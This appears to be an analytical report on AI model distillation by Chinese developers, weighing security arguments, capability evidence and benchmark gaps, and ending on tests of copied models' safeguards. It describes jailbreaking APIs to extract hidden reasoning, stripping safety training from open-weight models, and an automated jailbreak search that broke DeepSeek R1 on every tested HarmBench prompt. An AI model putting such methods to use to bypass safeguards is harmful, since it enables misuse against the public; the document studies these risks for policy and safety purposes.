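The accusers' case has five premises:

1. A rival can gain much of a frontier model's ability by training on its answers, faster and more cheaply than by doing the research itself.
2. The rival's model does not come with the original's safeguards.
3. Some of these abilities are dangerous without safeguards, above all in biology, chemistry and hacking.
4. Once a copy exists, its abilities can spread further, through open-weight releases or into military and intelligence systems.
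5. Copying shrinks the lead of developers who take precautions, and leaves them less room to take them.

If all five hold, distillation is a security threat as well as a commercial nuisance, and governments have a reason to help stop it.

Anthropic writes that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Officials have gone further. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a US official told Reuters that Washington believes it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Michael Kratsios was more guarded in the White House memo, quoted by Asia Times, where he conceded that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". These positions are hard to reconcile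 fully, because if the copies are worse than they appear, less of the dangerous capability has spread and the American lead is larger than it looks.

The accusers also describe the loss of safeguards differently. According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI told the House committee that safeguards often fall away when a rival copies capabilities, which allows wider misuse in areas such as biology and chemistry. That could happen through neglect, but Kratsios alleged that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

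Kratsios also said that copiers can undo the mechanisms that keep American models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking," and OpenAI complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censors answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. These are worries about political control. How heavily a model is censored does not determine whether it will refuse to help with a pathogen.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that the loss of safeguards is more serious because distillers choose what to copy. The abilities most worth extracting, such as scientific reasoning and writing and running code over long tasks, typically need strict safeguards. The Forum warns that a distilled model can keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of the teacher's safety training, which could make it more useful for cyberattacks.

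Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories can feed unprotected capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and that releasing a distilled model openly multiplies the risk. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes a "distillation cascade" in which a few Chinese laboratories extract capabilities from American models and other Chinese developers adopt them from published methods and open-weight releases. The capabilities then reach the armed forces through Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, which directs civilian technology to military use. Sanctions on the laboratories that first extracted the capabilities would do little to stop the later steps.

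The last premise concerns the United States' lead over China. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China partly to keep that lead. Anthropic, which supports the restrictions, argues that distillation gives Chinese companies a way around them and makes them look useless, because observers credit the resulting progress to Chinese ingenuity. Anthropic adds that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips, so it sees the copying as strengthening the case for export controls.

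Anthropic's report does not explain how a longer lead makes anyone safer. The usual reasoning is that a developer well ahead of its rivals can delay a release for more testing, while one whose advances are copied within weeks loses customers by waiting. OpenAI comes close to this argument when it accuses DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride", but it is referring to capabilities and does not mention safety work there. Bloomberg's account of the memo describes a commercial threat, because many Chinese models have no subscription fee and American companies have billions of dollars of infrastructure to pay for. Whether lost revenue leads to weaker precautions is a separate question.

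Some supporters of tough measures admit that the first premise is uncertain. The Just Security article recommends escalating sanctions but concedes that the public record does not yet show how much any particular laboratory relies on distillation. Another Just Security article says that the gain from a campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on which ability the copier wants and how well it can use the data.

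### A standard technique and interested accusers

At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official who described the exchange to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way of developing AI. It said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to such theft, but made no concrete commitments. China's public statements go further and reject the accusations outright.

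Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, has made a fuller argument from the technical side. Together with the Chinese position and the complaints of other critics, it gives four premises:

1. Developers everywhere train on the outputs of other models, mostly for harmless purposes.
2. Distillation contributes less to Chinese models than the accusers suggest.
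3. The real offence in the reported cases is fraud and jailbreaking, and the word "distillation" wrongly extends the blame to everyone who uses the technique.
4. The accusers have commercial and national interests in presenting copying as a safety threat, and the rules they want could do more harm than the copying.

Distillation is common. According to Lambert in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones. It can also be hard to say whether a model counts as distilled. Suppose a developer uses GPT to write training data for a small model that turns PDFs into clean text, runs the small model over a large archive, and trains a third model from scratch on the result. Lambert asks whether that third model is distilled from GPT, and anyone writing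 a law against distillation would have to answer that question.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models too. The comparison is imperfect because the makers of those models released them for others to use, while Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

On the second premise, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect. He thought the larger collections by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve their models, but did not consider distillation a crucial factor. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters much the same, listing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms,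 data and model design.

Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the effect might be limited because distilled answers mostly give a model its starting point, while the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert's post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* concludes that distillation is becoming less important as this later stage grows. It is a reply to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had argued that distillation now takes place during reinforcement learning and matters more than before.

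Lambert's third premise is partly an objection to terminology. In *The distillation panic*, Lambert proposes calling the Chinese companies' conduct jailbreaking or abuse, and wants American companies to be able to stop it. Anthropic also accepts that distillation is widely used and legitimate, so the two hold similar views on whether companies should be allowed to trick an API into revealing hidden reasoning.

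They are further apart on safety than this agreement suggests. If the danger lies in missing safeguards, it doesn't matter whether the copier used a stolen credit card. An American start-up that pays for its account and trains a model on Claude's answers to coding problems may get the same abilities without the same refusals. Lambert notes that terms forbidding the use of outputs to build competing models have gone largely unenforced. Before the recent Chinese cases, he knows of only one prominent case in which a provider restricted corporate accounts. A critic could take this as a sign that safety was never the main concern. The accusers could answer that a start-up is smaller, operates under American law and does not give its models to the Chinese military, but that objection is mostly about who gets the capability.

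The executive summary of the joint advisory partly supports the critics. In it, the agencies discuss shorter development times, lower costs and the threat to American technological leadership, but do not mention lost safety training. Fudan University (2026), in a Chinese academic reading of the White House memo, concludes that the aim is to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests.

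Lambert worries about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, or overreaction by legislators. A bill had already left a congressional committee, and Congress was also looking into American companies that build on Chinese models. Lambert does not expect an outright ban on open models. Vague liability or paperwork that small developers could not manage is more likely, and it might end American use of nearly all Chinese open-weight models. This would hurt Western academics and small companies, who would need at least six months to replace those models. The Chinese companies would probably continue copying.

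Anthropic would profit from less copying whether or not the copies were dangerous. That interest doesn't disprove the safety argument, but it is a reason to ask for outside evidence. The same applies to Chinese officials who call the technique harmless, and to Lambert and Beren, whose own organisations distil other developers' models.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Anthropic's February report also drew the simpler objection that the company had built Claude on other people's work without asking them. Elon Musk wrote on X that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". The Free Press Journal's *You've Stolen Data Too* recounts that X users added notes about a $1.5 billion settlement over millions of books from pirate libraries and pointed to a $3 billion lawsuit accusing Anthropic of torrenting tens of thousands of copyrighted songs. Critics replied that Musk's own AI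 companies face similar questions, and Musk later acknowledged in court that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

The facts behind the charge are fairly well established. According to a 2025 court judgment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded a collection of 196,640 books in early 2021, knowing they were unauthorised copies.

Anthropic has a legal reply. In the same judgment, Judge William Alsup found that training a model on books was fair use, which American copyright law permits without the author's consent. He did not extend this to the pirated copies Anthropic had kept. An American developer can therefore say that a court has accepted training on published books, whereas its Chinese rivals used false identities to get answers it had refused to sell them.

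The reply also helps distillers, who can argue that if learning from someone else's text is acceptable in itself, so is learning from Claude's answers. The remaining objection in both disputes is to how the developer got the text, by piracy in one case and by fraud and broken terms of service in the other. Anthropic can still point out that an API customer agrees not to build a competing model, whereas someone who buys a book usually makes no such promise. But that is a complaint about a contract, and Anthropic took books from pirate libraries without giving their writers a chance to offer one.

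Whether Anthropic is hypocritical has no bearing on whether a copied model is dangerous. A model that helps someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if its teacher model was trained on stolen novels. The charge of hypocrisy may still weaken Anthropic's claim to sympathy or compensation.

### Capability will spread by other routes

Some authors accept that the copying is real but doubt that stopping it should be the priority. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, comes closest to speaking for this view. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, finds strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies but thinks it unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason they keep up. She warns that focusing too narrowly on distillation could take attention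 from other threats.

A broader case for preparing for the spread has to combine Toner's testimony with arguments by others, who do not share a single programme:

1. If distillation stopped, other routes to the same capabilities would remain open.
2. Some distillation will continue for as long as companies sell access to their best models.
3. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, wherever its abilities came from.
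4. Measures that help whatever route a capability takes are therefore a better use of effort than measures aimed only at distillation.

Toner describes several other routes. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Theft of a model's weights would be worse than any of these. Researchers also carry secrets with them when they change jobs, and Chinese engineers make advances of their own.

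A company could also pay people to write the data that it now gets from Claude. Beren thinks China has plenty of experts who could do this as well as Western suppliers do, and suspects that Chinese laboratories distil mainly because hiring people is slower and more expensive. Kevin Xu similarly predicts in the newsletter Interconnected that cutting off distillation would be a temporary setback for some laboratories. He writes that it would hurt independent ones most, since large technology companies have rich data from their own products.

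Lambert supports the second premise, calling a full restriction on distillation "almost impossible" while models are available through so many services. A developer could keep its best models inside its own products, but Lambert does not expect a leading laboratory to give up its API soon. Lambert draws a different conclusion, though, and argues that restricting chip sales, which Anthropic also supports, would do far more.

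The third premise applies mainly to models that anyone can download. Lawfare cites May 2026 research showing that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models quickly and easily, and expects that someone will do so as more capable models come out. Open-weight models are already close to the frontier. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, matched the agentic capabilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Even if GLM-5.2 had learned all of Claude's refusals, its users could still have removed them with further training.

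Because the routes vary, Toner advises focusing work against distillation on measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and helping companies monitor misuse. Cruder defences would also flag legitimate customers and make American products less competitive.

Toner also wants developers to disclose the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the goals they train their models to pursue, why they think their precautions are sufficient, and how much they use AI to automate their own research. Depending on how sensitive the information is, it could go to the public, the government or independent auditors. Hardly any of it overlaps with the trade secrets that companies need to protect, so Toner argues that they should not use the fear of copying as an excuse to withhold it. Public disclosure might also show rival developers how to test and justify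 their own safeguards, though Toner's stated aim is to inform governments and the public.

In June 2026, leaders from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. The warning is a reason to prepare society's defences quickly, but it doesn't imply that governments should tolerate distillation. Toner doesn't draw that conclusion either, and wants American companies protected against the full range of thefts.

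A "temporary setback" for Chinese laboratories would still be valuable to anyone who thinks defence is the priority, because it might give software companies several extra months to find and fix the flaws that a new model could exploit.

Xu's answer, which Lambert relays in *The distillation panic*, is that companies that depend on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Cutting them off, Xu argues, could give the United States a short-term advantage but create stronger competitors later. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University gave a similar warning in November 2024, after using answers from OpenAI's o1 to train one of Alibaba's models. They said that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Xu's argument is about long-term competition, however, and would not reassure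 someone worried about cyberattacks next year.

### The disputed questions

Four questions divide these positions:

1. **How much capability does a rival gain?** The US official who spoke to Reuters calls distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while Toner and Lambert see one factor among several. The relevant comparison is with the model the rival would have built anyway, and the answer may differ by skill. A small average gain could hide a large one in hacking.
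2. **Are the copies less safe because of distillation?** A Chinese model may lack safeguards because its developer copied only the useful answers, or because that developer would have spent little on safety in any case. If the second explanation is right, stopping distillation might produce a weaker model, but not a more careful one.
3. **Does copying change what developers spend on safety?** A company that expects rivals to copy its work might test less and release sooner. It might also respond by restricting access to its best models, which could make them harder to misuse.
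4. **Can anyone stop the copying, and at what cost?** Anthropic and the American agencies believe that companies and governments acting together can reduce it. Lambert doubts that they can shut it off. Partial success could still be worthwhile if it bought enough time, provided the measures did not drive away too many legitimate customers and researchers.

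## How much capability rivals gain from distillation

How much a rival gains from distillation depends heavily on how good its own model already is and on whether it copies finished answers or the reasoning behind them. Researchers learned this gradually, after some early distilled models looked better than they were.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. The data cost less than $500. Within weeks, a group of university researchers released Vicuna, a larger LLaMA model trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They reported that Vicuna reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as rated by GPT-4.

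Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of the answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. On targeted tests, however, the trained models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters who did not check the facts could easily miss the errors. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

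The exception for well-covered tasks matters because copying one skill worked much better than copying a whole model, and the campaigns Anthropic describes mostly targeted particular skills such as coding and tool use.

Reasoning models increased what rivals can gain from distillation. A reasoning trace shows the student model how to try an approach, check a step, notice a mistake and start again, while a short answer gives it only a conclusion to imitate. The student can use the same procedure on problems that were never in the data, as long as its base model has the necessary knowledge.

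DeepSeek's distilled models were the first prominent example. The company trained them mostly on R1's reasoning, without reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists the Qwen versions' scores in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). MATH and AIME are mathematics tests, and GPQA covers science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
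| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on the harder AIME. Its score on GPQA, which has four options per question, is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An easy benchmark can therefore make a copy look much closer to the original than it is.

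DeepSeek also ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without giving it R1's traces. That model scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. For a developer with a mid-sized model and a limited budget, distilling R1 worked better than repeating the research.

Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *s1* (2025) that distillation can work with only 1,000 examples. They chose questions for difficulty, quality and variety, collected reasoning traces from a Gemini model that still displayed them, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The Qwen model's AIME score rose from 8 of 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50%). Training on all 59,000 questions in the original pool gave only slightly better results.

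### What the student could already do

A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics. The likeliest explanation for their effect is that the student already knew most of what it needed and used it unreliably. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts ($p = 0.1$) has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts ($n = 16$). Training that raises $p$ to 0.6 multiplies the model's single-attempt score by six, but it doesn't add any problems that the model couldn't already solve with repeated attempts.

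*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) supports this explanation for small models. The experiments used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them as it goes. Before training, each student failed to solve between 23% and 60% of the test problems in repeated attempts. Those problems accounted for at most an eighth of the improvement. No student solved as many problems in a single attempt after distillation as it had in many attempts before, and the smallest students stayed furthest below their teacher.

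Part of this comes from the method. A student model that practises on its own answers rarely finds a solution it could not find before, whereas training on the teacher's written solutions shows it such solutions directly. Even a small set of written solutions can have a large effect. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, a base model fine-tuned on fewer than 920 examples outperformed both the original model and models trained purely by reinforcement learning. The distilled model used far more logical connectors in its reasoning and more often considered a problem from several perspectives. These are habits of reasoning rather than new facts, and a few hundred demonstrations can plausibly teach them.

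*The Distillation Game* (2026) is closer to the disputed cases because the teachers were commercial American models that hide their full reasoning. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on the outputs of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For comparison, they also trained the same model on questions and final answers alone.

| Training data | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) |
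|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini traces | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude traces | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT traces | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Traces raised scores enormously on the easier test, GSM8K, and by one to five points on the harder one. Meta reports a GSM8K score of about 78% for its own fine-tuned version of the same model, so the model already had the knowledge, and much of the gain probably came from learning to set out an answer at all. Summaries of the reasoning taught the student less than full traces but still helped, so a company that displays only summaries reduces what a copier can learn but does not eliminate it.

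A better teacher does not always produce a better student. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) used as its teacher a program that calls a language model repeatedly in a branching tree, making 3 to 85 calls per problem. More calls improved the teacher almost every time, but the student, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, showed no clear trend as the number of calls rose. Training the student for more than two passes through the data did not help, and adjusting more of its parameters helped only a little. A larger student, with 4 billion parameters, outperformed the teacher.

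Most of these experiments used students with a few billion parameters, because such models are cheap to train. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A small student's limits should matter much less to a company training models of that size, so the academic results may understate how much a large developer can gain from distillation. They may also overstate the gain, since a strong model has less to learn about reasoning than a weak one. No published experiment has trained two copies of a frontier-scale model, one with a rival's answers and one without.

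### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026 Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies. A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. The length of an exchange, the price and the size of the training run here are all illustrative assumptions. At 2,000 tokens per exchange,

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 32\ \text{billion tokens}$$

At $15 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens of copied text cost $480,000. If the rival's base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the copied text equals about 0.2% of its training data.

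An exchange in which Claude works through a long coding task could be much longer than 2,000 tokens. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 in Interconnects, which changes the result considerably:

| Tokens per exchange | Total | Cost at $15 per million | Share of a 15-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 billion | $480,000 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | $2.4 million | 1.1% |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | $6 million | 2.7% |

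Copied answers go mostly into the later stages of training, so their volume should be compared with the data those stages use rather than with the whole run, of which even the highest figure is a small fraction. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from the web and books, gives it broad knowledge. The later stages teach it how to use that knowledge and need far less data. Lambert says the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 was 20 billion tokens, so 32 billion tokens is more than a complete set. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models needed only about 4 billion.

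Copied text is also cheaper than hiring experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. American developers pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for this work, and *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) puts those firms' earnings in the billions of dollars. Beren describes the practice as distilling from humans. On that view, a Chinese company that trains on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of the experts' work without hiring them.

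Token counts, however, are a poor way to rank the accused companies, because much of the traffic never becomes training text. Lambert writes that most distillation involves spending many tokens to clean and refine existing data into a few good ones. When Claude acts as a grader, it may output only a single score, but thousands of such scores can steer a whole reinforcement learning run. A hundred thousand exchanges could therefore matter more than several million, depending on how a company uses them.

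More data from a good teacher can make the student worse. Lambert reports many cases in which this happened unexpectedly, because a particular teacher's outputs interacted badly with the rest of the student's training data. Working out which outputs help is a research problem, and a company that is good at it will gain more from the same traffic. The gain also depends on what the rival lacks. A developer with no training pipeline for computer-using agents might improve greatly from a modest set of Claude's attempts at computer tasks, while one whose model is already strong at mathematical reasoning would gain little from another million solved equations.

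### Chips, people and ideas

Distillation is one of several ways a developer can make up for a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company that far behind in spending could invent better methods than its richer rivals, reproduce their inventions, or train on their models' outputs.

Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most promising of these. Without distillation, a developer would need several times more pretraining compute to match the distilled Qwen models' GPQA scores and several orders of magnitude more to match their MATH scores, so a single benchmark is not enough to judge the gain. Broader evidence suggests more modest gains. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one-sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part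 of the recipe, so its contribution was at most sixfold. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

If distillation reduces the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would perform as if it had about a third. This is a substantial gain, but the company would still be well behind. The calculation assumes that only the company with less computing power benefits, but American developers also distil their own best models, including some they never release.

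Companies with fewer chips do not obviously have an advantage in talent or original research. China's developers have made real advances, including DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention and the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to look for ways to use less computing power. But testing ideas also takes computing power. Epoch AI adds that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Published ideas help both sides. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and American developers can read DeepSeek's papers.

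Reinforcement learning is the main reason for doubting that distillation explains much of rivals' capability. Beren considers it the source of the largest gains, and Lambert writes that developers need it at scale to train the best models. Most of the computing goes into the student's own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. The difficult parts are building varied tasks, preventing the model from cheating on them and keeping the scores accurate. Beren points out that DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 from a base model without any reasoning examples. This was less efficient and gave slightly odd results, but it worked. A company could also have its own model answer each question many times, keep the correct answers and train on those.

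Beren's argument works best for tasks with checkable answers. For tasks that need judgement, a developer needs a grader, and DeepSeek allegedly used Claude as one. When another company's model does the grading, distillation contributes to reinforcement learning itself. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used Claude this way during a live training run in the first campaign, because the company had spread its access over so many accounts. A developer could still collect the grades beforehand and train a cheaper grader on them.

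Copying can also partly substitute for access to chips, because an American model's answer carries the benefit of computing that someone else paid for. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in the report carried by AsiaOne, that the attraction is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. A team can save a good answer to a hard question and train several models on it. But the team still needs chips for that training, and more of them as its models grow.

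Delays at two Chinese companies allow a rough comparison of how much chips and distillation matter. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that the release was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. Z.AI had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the person said that new American limits on overseas computing could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing entirely.

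If these accounts are right, greater difficulty copying American models has delayed Z.AI by some weeks so far, while losing overseas chips would delay Moonshot by at least six months. These figures are not directly comparable, because Z.AI has lost only part of its access to American models and the Moonshot figure assumes the loss of all its overseas computing. The sources are anonymous, and a delay does not measure how much weaker a model would have been if released on time. Still, the Z.AI report is the most direct evidence that distillation was giving a leading Chinese company something it could not quickly replace.

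### Distillation's share of Chinese progress

None of the public estimates includes a number. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people called it one factor among several. Both claims could be true, but the estimates conflict on what would happen if the copying stopped. Beren expects that this would not massively hamper the Chinese laboratories, while the official's view implies that it would.

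Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers at Alibaba, for example, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and score training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. This is good evidence that distillation is common, but most of the projects Reuters describes produced small or specialised models, which are a poor guide to how much capability DeepSeek or Moonshot gained from distilling American models.

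Kevin Xu's view that large technology companies need distillation less than independent laboratories rested partly on his observation, in Interconnected in June 2026, that Anthropic had not publicly accused any of the large companies. Anthropic has since attributed its highest count, by a wide margin, to Alibaba. Alibaba may still need distillation less than its smaller rivals do, but having other data evidently does not remove the incentive to distill.

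Distillation's "share" of a rival's progress is also hard to define, because its effect depends on the other factors. Claude's reasoning traces are of little use to a company without a strong base model, and building one requires chips and skilled engineers. If chips triple a laboratory's effective resources and distillation triples them again, the combined effect is ninefold. Removing either one cuts the total by two thirds, so each could be credited with most of the progress.

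tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, avoid this problem by asking what would change if the United States acted. They separate what Chinese developers could build with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training tasks as well as distillation. Tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because its influence is plausibly significant relative to how fixable it is. A modest contribution could then justify more effort than a larger one that nobody can stop.

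### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student model can outperform its teacher. One way is for the distiller to filter the teacher's answers. If a teacher solves a type of problem 60% of the time, a distiller who asks four times has a 97% chance of getting at least one correct solution. The distiller can discard the wrong ones, so the student trains only on correct solutions. The student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths and continue with reinforcement learning. These methods all depend on recognising correct answers, so they are easier to use for mathematics and coding than for medical or political advice.

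According to Lambert, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time the company's leading model, ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. He considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese model could overtake the American frontier in a similar way.

In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, written the day after the White House memo, Lebovic (2026) disputed the memo's statement that distilled copies fall short of the original. Lebovic wrote that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and gave the cybersecurity ability of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as an example. A distilled model with a lower average score than its teacher could still pose a serious risk if it matches or beats the teacher at hacking.

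Kimi K3 prompted the same argument in July, when it topped a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. Researchers quoted by the South China Morning Post also pointed to K3's technical innovations and the lack of evidence for the American claims (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The ranking is evidence that Moonshot did more than copy, but it doesn't rule out that copying helped, because a student model can outperform its teacher on a particular skill.

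### The size of the gap

The clearest long-run comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives approximate values read from Epoch AI's chart. The best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023. The lead fell to about 3 points with the release of R1 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3 scores 158.

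SCSP put the American frontier at about 142 points in January 2025. By June 2026 it had reached 163, a rise of about 21 points in 17 months. At that rate, five points equal about four months of progress.

The timing gives some reason to doubt that distillation explains most of the catching up. Nearly all the narrowing of the gap happened before R1, and the gap grew again during most of 2025, whereas the largest campaigns Anthropic has counted came in 2026. But OpenAI alleges copying before R1 too, and the volume of that traffic is not public. Chinese developers also started from a low level, where known methods bring quick gains. SCSP itself cautions that benchmark data alone cannot separate home-grown progress from the effects of distillation.

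Other measures, which mostly compare open-weight models with the leading closed ones, give a mixed picture:

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arena coding leaderboard | July 2026 | Kimi K3 ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 |
| China Daily's figure for Chinese and American models | October 2026 | Around 3% |
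| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models |

The July score comes from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, and the December score comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies released stronger models between July and December, which explains at least part of the wider gap. Artificial Analysis also sometimes changes the tests in its index, so the two scores may not be on the same scale.

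The state newspaper China Daily calls the 3% difference it reports the smallest on record. Such percentages can mislead. Kimi K3 scores 158 on Epoch AI's scale and Fable scores 163, which is also a gap of about 3%, and that gap represents months of work by some of the best-funded companies in the world.

Benchmark indices may also understate the average gap between the followers and the frontier, even if that gap has closed in coding. Lambert writes that the way Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often struggle to recall facts.

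## Whether copied models are less safe, and why

Kimi K3 trails the best American models by only a few months on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure whether it refuses harmful requests. Since January 2025 several groups have tested the safeguards of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, and most found them easier to break than those of the leading American models. It is much harder to establish whether distillation is the reason, because the companies also differ in other ways that affect safety.

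### DeepSeek's models in 2025

Cisco, the networking company, tested R1 with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania soon after its release. They picked 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and ran a program that automatically searched for a jailbreak for each one. It found one for all 50 prompts, an attack success rate of 100%. The test cost less than $50.

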